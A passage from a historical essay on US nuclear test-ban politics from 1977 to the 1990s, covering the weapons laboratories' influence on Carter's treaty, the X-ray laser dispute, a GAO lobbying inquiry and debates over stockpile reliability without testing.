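Tests accounted for about a third of the $681 million the administration had requested for nuclear weapons research, development and testing in 1978. But its written answers to Pell assumed that after a ban the laboratories would keep their test staff and move them to other work, at least for the first three to five years. As in the moratorium of 1958–61, the directors had more reason to fear that their laboratories would lose their purpose than that they would have to lay off staff.

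The same written answers show that a ban most threatened the development of new weapons. Pell had asked what the United States would want to test if a ban were one, two, three or five years away. The administration said that with a year or two left it would finish testing warheads for weapons the military already wanted, and that with three to five years it could also work on more advanced designs. Most of the work it listed was on new weapons, some of them with safer or longer-lasting parts. It thought new warheads highly unlikely once a ban took effect, though it also expected confidence in old weapons to decline gradually on both sides.

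Batzel told the senators that Livermore had recently compressed four years of work on several high-yield weapons into two years so that it could finish before the 150-kiloton limit was due to begin.

### From an indefinite treaty to three years

Carter's negotiators made good progress at first. The Soviet Union wanted to keep using nuclear explosions for civil engineering, and the Americans objected that other countries would then follow India, which had called its 1974 test peaceful. In early November 1977 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, offered a three-year ban on weapon tests with a three-year moratorium on peaceful explosions. Carter told his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, to "expedite an agreement". The American negotiators then persuaded the Soviets to accept an indefinite treaty.

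By the spring of 1978 the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the laboratories were questioning whether the stockpile would stay reliable without tests, and Carter scaled back his aim to a five-year treaty. The change dismayed Soviet officials. State Department officials looked for a benefit in the shorter term, arguing that countries such as India and South Africa might be more willing to sign. The British foreign secretary, David Owen, who was concerned about maintaining Britain's own weapons, saw the five-year limit as an advantage.

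The opponents still thought five years was too long. The laboratory directors, the Joint Chiefs and Energy Secretary James Schlesinger complained that Carter had made the decision without them. Burr found that they got the term cut to three years and obtained permission for small nuclear experiments.

In a letter to Carter that June, Vance tried to limit the damage. He asked why anyone needed experiments "at the hundreds of pounds or tons level" to check that weapons were reliable, and recommended allowing no more than a few pounds or a little above that. He pointed out that the United States would not want countries without nuclear weapons to run larger experiments, and that a treaty would have to apply the same rule to everyone. The same argument had come up twenty years earlier, when Teller asked for permission to fire shots of up to at least 100 tons during the moratorium.

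Vance was more troubled by a proposal to keep testing until a network of seismic stations was in place in the Soviet Union. Some officials thought installing the network might take four years, a year longer than the treaty they were considering would last. He doubted that the Soviets would agree, and asked whether the delay would destroy nearly all of the treaty's value in discouraging other countries from building bombs.

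Concern about old weapons does not easily explain why the proposed ban was cut from five years to three, since Agnew estimated that the stockpile could last at least ten. The directors had said that design skill would disappear within a few years, so a shorter ban mainly protected the ability to make new weapons. They would have answered that old warheads also depended on this skill, because only experienced designers could judge and repair them. That may be so, but then the immediate danger was to the designers' skill, while the public argument was about whether the bombs would work.

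### How much did the directors influence Carter?

Agnew and Batzel put their case to Carter in person in 1978. That August, three other insiders wrote to him to dispute it, saying that the country could keep its weapons reliable without nuclear tests. Norris Bradbury had run Los Alamos for 25 years before Agnew, Carson Mark had led its theoretical division, and the physicist Richard Garwin had worked on the first hydrogen bomb.

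The letter was politically useful to supporters of a ban because of who had signed it. Agnew's predecessor was now on the other side, so Carter could no longer think of the dispute as one between people who understood weapons and people who did not. But the letter did not bring back the longer treaty. When Carter's senior officials sent him their views in September, the proposed term was three years.

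Carter replied to Zbigniew Brzezinski, his national security adviser, that he was inclined "to go ahead with a 3-year treaty" and to conclude it together with SALT II, the arms treaty he was negotiating with the Soviets. If Agnew meant that he and Batzel had talked Carter out of a test ban, this reply contradicts him. They may well have helped reduce the term from five years to three, since the change followed complaints from them and others. But Burr writes that the papers on that decision are not available, so nobody can yet say how much the directors influenced it compared with Schlesinger or the Joint Chiefs.

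The Joint Chiefs objected for reasons that did not depend on the laboratories. They wanted a new threshold treaty that would allow tests of three to five kilotons. General Bernard Rogers, their acting chairman, saw no "causative relationship" between a test ban and the spread of nuclear weapons, because countries decided whether to build bombs according to their vital interests. He proposed a new study of the ban's risks to national security. Paul Warnke, Carter's arms-control director, refused, partly because he thought it "singularly inappropriate" for a study to question the president's judgement. Warnke was defending a decision Carter had already made, but his refusal gave opponents a reason to say that the administration did not want to hear about the risks.

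Schlesinger, whose department owned the laboratories, brought the laboratory directors' doubts into the Cabinet. He had chaired the AEC under Nixon and already had his own views on testing. Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, was a former Livermore director who had supported the 1963 treaty. He also raised doubts and was interested in a lower threshold as an alternative to a complete ban. Brzezinski had thought a comprehensive ban a "nonstarter" from the beginning.

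They shared a worry about the Senate, where SALT II would need two-thirds of the votes. Both Schlesinger and Brown gave that treaty much higher priority than the test ban. Schlesinger warned Carter of a "confrontation" with Congress over the test ban, in which criticism from the Joint Chiefs and the laboratory directors was likely to strengthen the opposition. Brzezinski shared the concern and wanted to find out whether the Soviets would let the test-ban talks drag on. The directors could therefore influence policy without persuading Carter that they were right, as long as his advisers believed that senators would listen to the directors and that the quarrel might lose votes for SALT II. This was probably the directors' greatest source of influence.

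Carter himself also weakened the effort to ban tests. In January 1979, hoping to end Chinese tests in the atmosphere, he offered the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping help with testing underground. State Department officials learned of the offer weeks later and feared it would feed Soviet suspicion and make American support for a test ban look insincere. Carter later limited the offer to unclassified technology.

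Relations with Moscow worsened through 1979, and that December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Herbert York, by then the American negotiator, said later that after the invasion "all was lost". Officials still met at the White House about the test ban in July 1980, according to the Office of the Historian's *Comprehensive Test Ban; Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, a list of State Department and White House papers. Two more meetings followed in September, but their files concern a Soviet nuclear test.

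The strongest case for blaming the laboratories rests on timing. In late 1977 the Soviets accepted a treaty without an end date, and a year later they were moving towards American positions on seismic stations and inspections. The United States government spent much of that year divided over weapon reliability. If it had settled its position sooner, it might have signed a treaty well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. But the treaty would still have needed approval from the Senate, where even SALT II never came to a vote, and the Joint Chiefs would have opposed it whatever the laboratories did.

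### The X-ray laser

President Reagan did not want a comprehensive ban, and in October 1982 the Federation of American Scientists announced in its newsletter that he had buried it. The next year he called for a defence against Soviet missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative. A test ban would have stopped Livermore's most ambitious contribution, the X-ray laser, a bomb-powered beam weapon for use against missiles or satellites.

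The laser therefore gave supporters of testing a reason to continue that was unrelated to the condition of old bombs. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates government spending for Congress, examined the programme after press reports that one of its instruments was faulty. GAO reported in *SDI Program* (1986) that nobody disputed that the tests had produced an X-ray laser beam, but that many issues remained unresolved, including how powerful the beam was. The intense pulse had interfered with the device that measured it, and some of the early power figures were inaccurate. Livermore had presented results to the missile-defence office in June 1985 and had to return with corrected ones in July.

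The programme was nonetheless asking for more tests. The Defense Department was already providing $20 million that year for Livermore's work on the laser and proposed to transfer another $62 million to the three weapons laboratories, mostly for Livermore. The Energy Department said the extra money could speed up testing. Its main argument was that the Soviets might build such a laser first, and that the United States could judge this danger only by doing the research itself. A disappointing American test could not have refuted that argument, because Soviet scientists might still succeed where Livermore had failed.

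In October 1987 the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that Roy Woodruff, who had been in charge of the research, was accusing Teller and his colleague Lowell Wood of giving the government "overly optimistic, technically incorrect" information about the laser. Woodruff had resigned as Livermore's associate director for defense systems two years earlier. In April 1987 he had filed a grievance with the University of California, alleging that Batzel had retaliated against him. He also said that Batzel had stopped him from correcting what Teller and Wood had told officials.

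GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) compares the documents in detail. On 22 December 1983, Teller wrote to George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, that three measurements from a nuclear test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. Six days later, Woodruff drafted a letter to tone this down. He described "solid qualitative agreement", which implied that the scientists understood much less, and wrote that the laser was not ready for engineering. Batzel preferred that he not send it, explaining that Keyworth was a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos and knew that Teller was a "technical optimist".

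A year later Teller made much stronger claims for a new design, Super-Excalibur, in letters to Paul Nitze, the chief arms negotiator, and Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser. He told Nitze that "a single X-ray laser module the size of an executive desk" could potentially shoot down every Soviet land-based missile, if they all came into its field of view. At the time Super-Excalibur was mainly a set of calculations, and nobody had tested the concept in a nuclear explosion.

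Woodruff drafted a reply to Nitze too. He wrote that with current funding the laboratory could not reach even the much lower brightness of the original design, Excalibur, before the end of the century. He thought a weapon like the one Teller had described was "not impossible, but very unlikely." Batzel again preferred that the letter not be sent. He told GAO that he had no problem with what Woodruff had written about the laser, but that Woodruff should not ask Nitze for money, since budget requests went through the Energy Department. Woodruff briefed Nitze for about two hours that February and said he had covered Teller's letter in detail, but he left nothing in writing. He never discussed the matter with McFarlane.

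In 1958 Teller had complained that the White House staff would keep his views from Eisenhower. Now he could write directly to the president's senior advisers, while the man responsible for the research could not reply to him in writing. The episode resembles the clean-bomb affair of 1957, except that this time a director had the correction and chose not to send it. His laboratory stood to gain from the optimistic claims, although GAO's interviews do not show that this was his reason.

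GAO found that Livermore's official statements about the laser, including some of Woodruff's own, were similar to most of the ones he objected to. In January 1984, less than three weeks after drafting his first correction, Woodruff sent Keyworth and other officials a memorandum that described two of the three measurements as "in excellent quantitative agreement with predictions". The laboratory's May 1984 plan also supported Teller's timetable for Excalibur, although it assumed budgets that the laboratory never received. When GAO asked Livermore scientists who knew the programme whether the disputed statements were accurate, they disagreed with one another.

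GAO's comparison does not clear Teller, because GAO measured his claims against the laboratory's official statements without checking whether those statements were correct. If Teller's claims resembled the official ones, both may have been too optimistic. George Miller, who had succeeded Woodruff and led the writing of Livermore's 1987 report on reliability, told GAO that the laser had not been ready for engineering in 1983 and still was not. In 1986 Batzel told a House committee that no data supported the claim about the desk-sized weapon, though he later added that no data refuted it.

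The Energy Department had already commissioned two investigations, one by George Dacey, a president of Sandia, and the other by John Foster, the former Livermore director who had opposed the 1963 treaty. They concluded that Teller and Wood had been optimistic but had spoken only for themselves. Foster reported that the officials who received their claims did not feel misled. Dacey thought that Batzel had acted within his rights, though he conceded that the record would have been more complete if Woodruff had put more of his views in writing. Both investigators knew the subject well, but both had run weapons laboratories, and the department might have reassured its critics more by choosing at least one who had not.

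Woodruff supported developing the laser. In a draft circulated inside Livermore in early 1985, he called Super-Excalibur "a very good idea" that the laboratory should develop as quickly as possible, and in his unsent letter to Nitze he suggested spending about $150 million a year on Excalibur. He and Teller worked for the same laboratory and wanted the same programme, but they disagreed about how much the tests had shown.

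Saying so in public was risky. John Herrington, the energy secretary, visited Livermore and told reporters that he did not want scientists "going public on opposite sides of the issue" if it would damage the laboratory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*. He thought they should argue it out internally. The Los Angeles Times' *Arms Cut Spells 'Turning Point' for Livermore Lab* quotes a scientist with more than 30 years at Livermore as saying, "You cross Teller at your peril here."

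Representative Pete Stark called GAO's report misleading and biased and asked for a retraction, which GAO refused, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989). In March 1989 a House subcommittee under John Dingell began its own inquiry and planned to interview 50 people. FoundSF's *UC Berkeley*, an account sympathetic to Woodruff, says that lawyers for the university and the Energy Department obstructed the interviews. The United States never built an X-ray laser weapon.

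### The lobbying inquiry of 1987

Since Reagan would not negotiate a ban, members of Congress who wanted one proposed legislation to restrict American tests. The Energy Department and its laboratories tried to dissuade other members from supporting it. Critics alleged that the department was improperly using contractors to help it lobby, and Congress asked GAO to investigate.

A senator had raised a similar complaint before. GAO's *Public Information Activities Relating To The Atomic Energy Commission's Underground Nuclear Tests* (1971) responded to Mike Gravel of Alaska, who had questioned the AEC's spending on public information about its tests at Amchitka Island. He had heard, for example, that the AEC had rented a hotel suite in Anchorage and staffed it with public-relations people. His complaint concerned publicity aimed at citizens, while the 1987 dispute was about briefings for Congress.

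GAO found that the Energy Department had briefed members of Congress and their staff extensively to influence their views on testing. A criminal statute restricts lobbying by federal agencies, but GAO's *Reports Issued in October 1987* (1987) explains that the Justice Department had interpreted it to forbid only "grass-roots" campaigns, in which officials stir up the public to put pressure on Congress. Officials could still give Congress information and state their opinions on a bill, so the briefings did not violate the statute.

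There is good reason for that interpretation, since Congress could hardly vote sensibly on nuclear testing without hearing from the people who did it. Members sometimes asked to hear from them, as they had with Livermore's 1987 report on reliability. But the law did nothing to ensure that members heard from insiders who disagreed, and most members could not check what the briefers told them about classified tests.

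Most of the laboratories' staff worked for contractors, and the government had a separate rule against reimbursing contractors for lobbying. GAO's *Nuclear Test Lobbying* (1987) found that the Energy Department had interpreted this rule as allowing it to pay for activities it had approved. The department, which wanted testing to continue, could therefore approve its contractors' help in arguing for testing and pay for it with money from Congress. GAO also concluded that the department's use of laboratory staff did not follow the budget office's rules on contractors, and that the department kept ordering work from a contractor without using the work.

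GAO made three recommendations, and its own follow-up record, GAO's *Nuclear Test Lobbying* (1987), gives the results:

- The department should drop a requirement in its regulations for an advance agreement before the lobbying rule applied to the contractors that ran its laboratories. The department replied that the rule already applied to all of them.
- It should write regulations to bring its use of laboratory staff into line with the budget office's rules, or else justify any exceptions. The department said that it had enough regulations and offered to send its staff a memorandum about them. GAO recorded this recommendation as not implemented.
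- It should decide whether to continue one disputed task in a contract, and supervise the work properly if it did.

The Senate went further than GAO. On 13 November 1987, five weeks after the report came out, it approved a spending-bill amendment that restricted the Energy Department's use of its funds to influence legislation. GAO had examined whether the briefings were legal and properly paid for, so its findings do not show whether the briefings changed any votes. The department removed the disputed task from the contract but continued the work under other tasks.

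## Did keeping weapons reliable require nuclear tests?

In March 1987, six members of Congress asked Roger Batzel, Livermore's director, to lend them Ray Kidder, a physicist at the laboratory who doubted its case for testing. They wanted Kidder to study whether past problems with warheads proved that the country needed nuclear tests to find or fix faults. The alternative was to inspect the weapons, test their non-nuclear parts and rebuild them when necessary. Batzel agreed, but also arranged for George Miller, who ran Livermore's weapons programme, to write a separate report. Congress received both reports that October, and they reached opposite conclusions.

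Opponents of a test ban had relied mainly on the danger of secret Soviet tests. Kincade, in *Banning nuclear tests*, noted that under Carter they shifted their emphasis to the reliability of American weapons. Outsiders found this argument harder to check because studying American warheads required a security clearance, while seismologists anywhere could study Soviet explosions.

### Why a stored bomb might fail

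A nuclear weapon spends decades in storage, with radioactive metal, chemical explosives and plastics packed close together. Miller and colleagues compared the resulting ageing to plastic growing brittle in sunlight. Most of the changes do little harm, but a minor one can cause a major failure if it weakens boosting. The primary may then release too little energy to ignite the secondary, the stage that supplies most of a thermonuclear weapon's yield, and the weapon may produce only a small fraction of its intended yield.

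Engineers could replace the ageing parts, but Miller and colleagues, like Batzel in 1977, doubted that engineers could copy an old weapon exactly. Written specifications always left gaps that factory workers had learned to fill. Engineers also could not always stockpile the materials they needed. One organic material in the W68, the warhead for the Poseidon submarine missile, had to be mixed just before use, like epoxy glue. Its ingredients changed significantly after two years in storage, even when refrigerated.

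Somebody then had to decide whether a small difference mattered. The computer programs of the 1980s could not settle this, because they simplified the physics and an error in an early step made every later step less accurate. Designers therefore had to rely on their own judgement, which Miller and colleagues expected a ban to erode. Miller and colleagues also feared that if responsible engineers refused to certify a rebuilt weapon, their superiors would find someone who would. They thought this kind of pressure had caused the Challenger shuttle accident the year before.

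### Fifteen weapons with problems

Livermore had put 16 weapon designs into service since 1958, and Los Alamos 25. Miller and colleagues listed 15 designs that had needed further nuclear tests to identify or resolve a problem. They wrote that in three-quarters of these cases, the laboratories had discovered the problem through testing.

The most disturbing case was the W52, the warhead for the army's Sergeant missile. In 1959 two accidents with its chemical explosive killed six people at Los Alamos. The laboratory switched to a safer explosive during the moratorium, relying on calculations and non-nuclear experiments. Its scientists were so confident in the new design that they did not test it promptly when testing resumed in 1961, and the weapon entered service in April 1962. When they tested one, it produced only a fraction of its expected yield, too little to be militarily acceptable.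 They redesigned it and tested the new version successfully within three months.

| Weapon | Problem | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| W52 (Sergeant missile) | New explosive greatly reduced the yield | Nuclear test after deployment |
| W47 (Polaris missile) | Corroded safety device would have made many warheads duds | Inspection of sampled warheads |
| W45, B43 and five others | Radioactive ageing could reduce the yield | Nuclear tests of aged weapons |
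| W68 (Poseidon missile) | Explosive was decomposing | Inspection |
| W80 (air-launched cruise missile) | Primary gave very little yield when cold | Nuclear test just before deployment |
| W84 (ground-launched cruise missile) | Production model gave less yield than expected | Nuclear test after a year in service |
| B61 (bomb) | Switch to a safer explosive; sensitivity to cold | New safety standards; nuclear test |
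| W79 (artillery shell) | Factory could not make a complex part | Known before deployment |
| Unnamed Livermore weapon | Possible nuclear yield in an accident | Not disclosed |

Several of these weapons also had trouble with one-point safety. A weapon is one-point safe if an accident that sets off its chemical explosive at a single point will not produce a significant nuclear explosion. Failing this standard is serious, but a weapon that fails it can still work perfectly in war.

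The list is less varied than its length suggests, because seven of the 15 designs shared one problem, an unexpected sensitivity to the decay of a radioactive component. Nine of the 15 were in service by 1964, according to the laboratory's own chronology, and designers had finished some of those during the moratorium, when they could not test. Of the later cases, Livermore had knowingly deployed the W79 with less capability than the army wanted, and Los Alamos had caught the W80's fault before the weapon went into service.

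### The reply from Bradbury, Kidder and DeWitt

Bradbury, Mark and Garwin told Carter in 1978 that the country could do without nuclear tests as long as nobody tried to improve the weapons. They wrote that the laboratories had kept the stockpile in order almost entirely by taking weapons apart and inspecting them. The laboratories had very rarely fired a stored weapon just to check it, and the problems inspectors found had almost never required a nuclear test.

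Bradbury had already said this less formally. When Jeremy Stone, the director of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), visited him that year and asked about reliability testing, Bradbury "almost snorted" and asked if people were using that against the treaty, according to Stone's account in FAS's *Public Interest Report* (1978). Other people told Stone that the laboratories had never fired randomly chosen weapons to measure reliability, though they had occasionally tested a type after inspectors found something wrong.

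Hugh DeWitt, a theoretical physicist at Livermore, argued publicly in the 1980s that the need to check old weapons was a poor reason to keep testing. He also complained that the laboratories' design policies were making a ban harder to reach. The University of California's advisory committee considered a stronger charge, that designers had deliberately made weapons that would need testing, and rejected it. But the committee agreed that the laboratories could have designed sturdier weapons if the military had made endurance a high priority. The military ranked size and weight second in its requirements, after nuclear safety. Miller and colleagues conceded that different priorities would probably have led to different designs.

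The critics were right that few tests were meant to check old weapons. But many tests of new designs used primaries from the production line, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002), so designers also learned something from them about the weapons in storage. Counting only the tests meant to check reliability therefore understates how much the laboratories learned about reliability from testing.

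The 1978 letter also overstated its case. Sampling of W47 warheads had revealed a fault that would have left much of the Polaris force useless, and Livermore used a nuclear test to certify the replacement primary. Inspectors also found that the W68's explosive was decomposing, and the laboratory again wanted to test the repair. But the letter was right about how most problems were found and fixed. Miller and colleagues themselves wrote that the laboratories had fixed most faults without testing the repair. Their figure of three-quarters applied only to weapons they had chosen because those weapons had needed tests.

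### Two reports from one laboratory

In *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons*, Kidder (1987) reviewed the 14 weapon designs that opponents of a ban cited most often and concluded that these cases had "little if any relevance" to the 1987 stockpile. He thought existing weapons were reliable, and robust enough that engineers could remake them without a nuclear test.

In *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans*, a reply to the weapons analyst J. W. Rosengren, he argued that three of the worst cases, the W45, W47 and W52, arose because the weapons had entered service without adequate testing. If so, these cases were a reason not to deploy new designs during a ban, and nobody would need to deploy them if the country kept the weapons it had already tested.

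Miller and colleagues replied that there was "no such thing as a 'thoroughly tested' weapon", since no budget would cover tests in every condition a weapon might face. Their example was the W80. Los Alamos had tested the warhead's primary at low temperature without a nuclear explosion and seen no sign of trouble, and earlier nuclear tests at other temperatures had succeeded. Yet in a full nuclear test at low temperature, the primary produced too little energy to ignite the secondary. As late as 1987, designers could not reproduce the failure by calculation from basic physics.

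The W80 case proves that non-nuclear tests could miss a fatal fault, but not that old weapons need testing for ever. Once designers knew to test in the cold, they tested several other weapons that way, and a government preparing for a ban could finish such tests before the ban took effect. How much to worry about the remaining untested conditions was a matter of judgement.

The W84 was a better example for the laboratory's side. Its production model differed from the final test version in several small ways that experts had judged harmless. Three years after the last yield test of the development version, designers fired a production model that had been in service for a year, and its yield was lower than they expected. None of the known changes could explain the loss, alone or together. Engineers who rebuilt a warhead during a ban would be making the same kind of small changes, but they couldn't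 check the effects with a nuclear test. Still, a further nuclear test satisfied Livermore that the W84 was not close to failure.

Both sides could cite the W68 warhead as evidence. Livermore replaced its decomposing explosive with a more stable one that it had already tested during development. A test of a rebuilt warhead gave a disappointing yield, and designers never found out why. Miller and colleagues took this as proof that rebuilding was risky. But the yield was acceptable, and Livermore had chosen to change the explosive when it could have rebuilt the warhead every five years with the original material, at great expense and inconvenience to the navy. Miller and colleagues thought that rebuilding with the original material might also have reduced the yield, but they could not say whether it would have.

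The two reports agreed on more than their conclusions suggest. Both described the 1987 stockpile as highly reliable and recommended preparing for a ban. Miller and colleagues wrote that the country could redesign its weapons to depend less on tests if it accepted larger and heavier ones. They also thought the old ageing problem was solved and unlikely to recur in the same form. The reports disagreed about how far past surprises predicted future ones and how long designers' judgement would last.

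Some supporters of tighter limits were less sure than Kidder that the country could do without any tests. Feiveson, Paine and von Hippel (1987), in *A Low-Threshold Test Ban Is Feasible*, proposed a limit that would still allow about one reliability test a year of up to 15 kilotons.

### How reliable is reliable enough?

Tests could never have measured a weapon's reliability with much precision. If each weapon of a type works with probability r, the chance that ten tests in a row succeed is r¹⁰. This falls to 5% when r is about 0.74, so ten perfect tests would show, with 95% confidence, only that at least 74% of the weapons worked. A typical design had fewer than ten tests. Showing 90% reliability with the same confidence would take 29 successes in a row. Doing that for all 28 designs in the 1987 arsenal would take 812 tests, almost as many as the United States has ever conducted underground.

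Weapons scientists knew that there were far too few nuclear tests to provide good statistics on reliability. The American Physical Society's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and US National Security* states that the laboratories always assumed a reliability of 1.0 for the nuclear components, which they justified by careful design and inspection. The laboratories' best argument for testing was therefore that it corrected designers' judgement and calculations.

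Physics also could not determine how much reliability the country needed, so people who agreed on how likely a weapon was to fail could still disagree about a test ban. Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist, told senators in 1977 that military planners might gradually lose some confidence in their weapons under a ban, and that he thought this would be good. A country planning a surprise attack needs nearly all its weapons to work, while a country deterring one needs its enemy to believe that enough of them will. Michael May, a former director of Livermore, thought such uncertainty was dangerous in forces that neither side could give up.

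### More than three decades without a test

The United States last tested a nuclear weapon in September 1992. In 1995 JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who advise the government on defence, published *Nuclear Testing*, with contributions from veteran weapons designers. The study expressed high confidence in the weapons the country planned to keep. It judged that explosions too small to start boosting would be of limited value, and that tests of about 500 tons would be more useful but would add little if they continued for only a few years before a ban.

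By 1997 the laboratories had maintained the stockpile for five years without a test. Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos, wrote that there had been "several instances" in which his staff would once have resolved a problem with a test in the kiloton range. Instead they relied on calculations, laboratory experiments, old test data and a review by Livermore, and he was confident enough in the results to certify the weapons. His letters appear in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' hearing record, *Safety and Reliability of the U.S. Nuclear Deterrent* (1997).

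Bruce Tarter, Livermore's director, gave a similar account. His laboratory was strengthening the structure of the W87, a missile warhead, and would have tested the change if it could, but he expected to certify it without a test. He also pointed out that the 150-kiloton limit had prevented full tests of the largest weapons since the 1970s, and that the laboratories had stayed confident in those weapons by relying on old data and their understanding of the physics.

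Neither director thought the new methods were as good as testing. Hecker warned against "rising confidence but diminishing competence". His laboratory had just adapted the B61 bomb to penetrate the ground, and he expected to certify it with more uncertainty than if he had tested it. He would not certify a new, light, high-yield design without a test, though he might accept a heavy one with large safety margins.

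James Schlesinger, Carter's former energy secretary, told the same hearing that confidence in the weapons would inevitably decline, substantially over the decades. The weapons had an expected shelf life of about 20 years, and he thought nobody could yet know how far the new programme would make up for the lack of tests. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decline of the Nuclear Stockpile* later quoted him saying that the directors had reported a slow decline since 1992. That is compatible with what Hecker and Tarter wrote, because a director can be less confident in a weapon than before and still confident enough to certify it.

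Later reviews were more favourable about maintaining weapons without tests. The Academy's 2002 committee mainly judged that the United States could maintain confidence in its existing weapons under a ban if the programme had enough money and spent it well, in a passage reprinted by the Acronym Institute. In the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a second committee found that weapons scientists had discovered and resolved significant problems without testing. It also found notable problems in maintaining facilities and staff, which Miller and colleagues had worried about in 1987.

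This success is partly because a ban leaves most of a weapon open to testing. A typical modern weapon has about 6,000 parts, and the National Academies note that the treaty restricts tests only of the nuclear subsystem, which contains the primary and the secondary. Most ageing problems occur outside that subsystem, according to the American Physical Society.

Plutonium was the biggest unknown. The plutonium in the pit, the core of a weapon's primary, slowly decays, which damages the metal and leaves helium inside it. Hecker wrote in 1997 that nobody had the data to say whether this would eventually make weapons unsafe or unreliable. The American Physical Society reports that government scientists first put the minimum lifetime of a pit at 45 to 60 years and later raised it to 100. The Department of Defense states that all the weapons in the current stockpile date from the 1970s and 1980s,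 so the oldest pits are approaching the lower estimate or have already reached it. In 2019 JASON called for more research on plutonium ageing and urged the government to restore its ability to make pits as soon as it could.

The most recent call for new tests came from concern about other countries. In April 2025 Brandon Williams, President Trump's nominee to run the agency that oversees the laboratories, told senators that he would not advise resuming explosive tests. That October Trump wrote that other countries' testing programmes had led him to order tests "on an equal basis" with them. Days later Chris Wright, the energy secretary, said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

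Miller and colleagues had predicted that the laboratories could not keep the stockpile reliable for long without tests. By their own judgement, the laboratories have now kept it reliable without tests for 34 years. This is strong evidence against the prediction, but nobody has fired one of the weapons to confirm that judgement. The laboratories could also have lost competence without noticing, as Batzel feared, and still have issued a run of favourable certificates. Tarter proposed checking whether new computer programs could reproduce the results of old tests, including the failures. This is only a partial check because the people writing the programs can look up those results.

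### Would it have worked in 1978?

Much of this success depended on tools that Bradbury, Mark and Garwin did not have. The laboratories now use far more powerful computers, better X-ray images of imploding metal and experiments with plutonium that stop short of a chain reaction. Some critics thought the country could have managed with less. In 1997 Kidder argued in *Nature* that the government's plans had serious flaws and that remaking proven weapons would be better, according to a summary in FAS's *Reports by Ray Kidder*. The Los Alamos Study Group complained in *Stockpile Stewardship* that JASON had endorsed most of the planned new facilities in 1994 without explaining why the country needed them. Since the government built many of them, nobody knows whether remaking proven weapons would have been enough.

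The years from 1992 to 1997 are the closest thing to a trial of the 1978 letter's proposal. Hecker wrote that the new tools were still immature and that his staff relied heavily on experienced designers, much as the letter had proposed. The period also lasted five years, as long as the treaty Carter had wanted in the spring of 1978. But the designers of the 1990s had 14 more years of test data and much better computers.

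Livermore's list of 15 weapons can also be used to judge how a test ban in 1978 would have affected reliability. The W79, W80 and W84 entered service in the 1980s, so a ban would have kept them and their faults out of the stockpile. The B61's sensitivity to cold probably affected versions with the new explosive, which were not yet in service in 1978 either. Apart from the unnamed weapon, only the W68 remains. Its explosive would have kept decomposing, and Livermore would have had to rebuild thousands of Poseidon warheads without testing the result. When Livermore did rebuild and test the W68, the yield was lower than its designers had predicted, but the navy could still use the warhead.

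## Why did the laboratories accept an end to testing in the 1990s?

On 7 October 1999 the directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia told the Senate Armed Services Committee that, with enough money and good people, they could probably maintain the country's nuclear weapons without testing them. Twelve years earlier, Livermore's weapons leaders had told Congress that the weapons would not stay reliable for long without tests. In between, the Soviet Union had collapsed, the United States had stopped testing, and the government had promised the laboratories a decade of new machines. Perhaps the government bought their consent, or perhaps it gave them a scientific substitute for testing that was good enough to answer their objection. The same money would have done both, so it is hard to tell which happened.

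### The law of 1992

The end of the Cold War removed much of the reason for testing before anyone had negotiated a ban. Most American tests were for developing new weapons, and in September 1992 President Bush halted the deployment of new ones, according to Siegfried Hecker, then the director of Los Alamos. That autumn Congress passed a law, sponsored by Senators Mark Hatfield, James Exon and George Mitchell, that paused American tests and then allowed up to 15 more, as a step toward a comprehensive ban in 1996.

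Bush asked Congress to loosen the law in January 1993, shortly before he left office. He argued that 15 tests would not teach scientists enough to do without testing afterwards. Robert Barker, a former weapon designer who worked for Livermore's director, later made a related complaint to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, that the 1992 law stopped the explosions before new methods of prediction had been checked against them. Congress had ordered a programme in the late 1980s to reduce the need for tests, and its managers had planned to check each new method against real explosions before anyone decided to stop testing. The objection was fair on engineering grounds, since engineers would normally calibrate a new instrument before retiring the old one.

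Before it was clear whether the pause would last, Hecker flew back from Washington and told his staff that they must immediately turn from testing to understanding the weapons better, so that they would be ready if the pause became permanent. At the time, he had no promise of money for this work.

For the next nine months officials debated whether to use the 15 tests. The laboratories wanted them, and Hecker said the aim was to prepare for a ban. The new president, Bill Clinton, ruled them out for what Hecker called policy reasons. The armed services may not have pressed hard for them. Senator Carl Levin said in 1997 that the navy had declined a chance to test a safer submarine warhead because it was satisfied with the one it had. Barker, who had left the Pentagon in May 1992, could not confirm this. But he said Bush's own report had described a crash programme for a safer warhead as unwise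 and gradual development through continued testing as preferable.

Hecker wrote that by August 1995 the laboratories' budgets had been falling "precipitously" for six years, some of his best people had left or were preparing to, and the factories that made weapon parts were in disarray. He added that the prospect of an occasional test had become an obstacle because it discouraged people from committing to another way of working.

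### How small is zero?

By then the argument was about whether to allow very small explosions. For 18 months American negotiators in Geneva had proposed to ban every test except hydronuclear ones, in which a chain reaction begins but releases less energy than four pounds of high explosive. The Defense Department wanted to allow explosions equivalent to up to 500 tons of TNT. Robert Bell of the National Security Council explained why in the White House's *Press Briefing by Special Assistant to the President for Defense Policy* (1995).

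Bell said every agency agreed that the country would need no tests once the stewardship programme was complete, in about ten years. But if inspectors found a serious fault before then, engineers might have to rebuild an entire weapon design that the country could not retire. They would then want to test the rebuilt version at least as far as boosting, which would require a yield of about 500 tons. The Pentagon proposed that the treaty include a right to conduct such a test.

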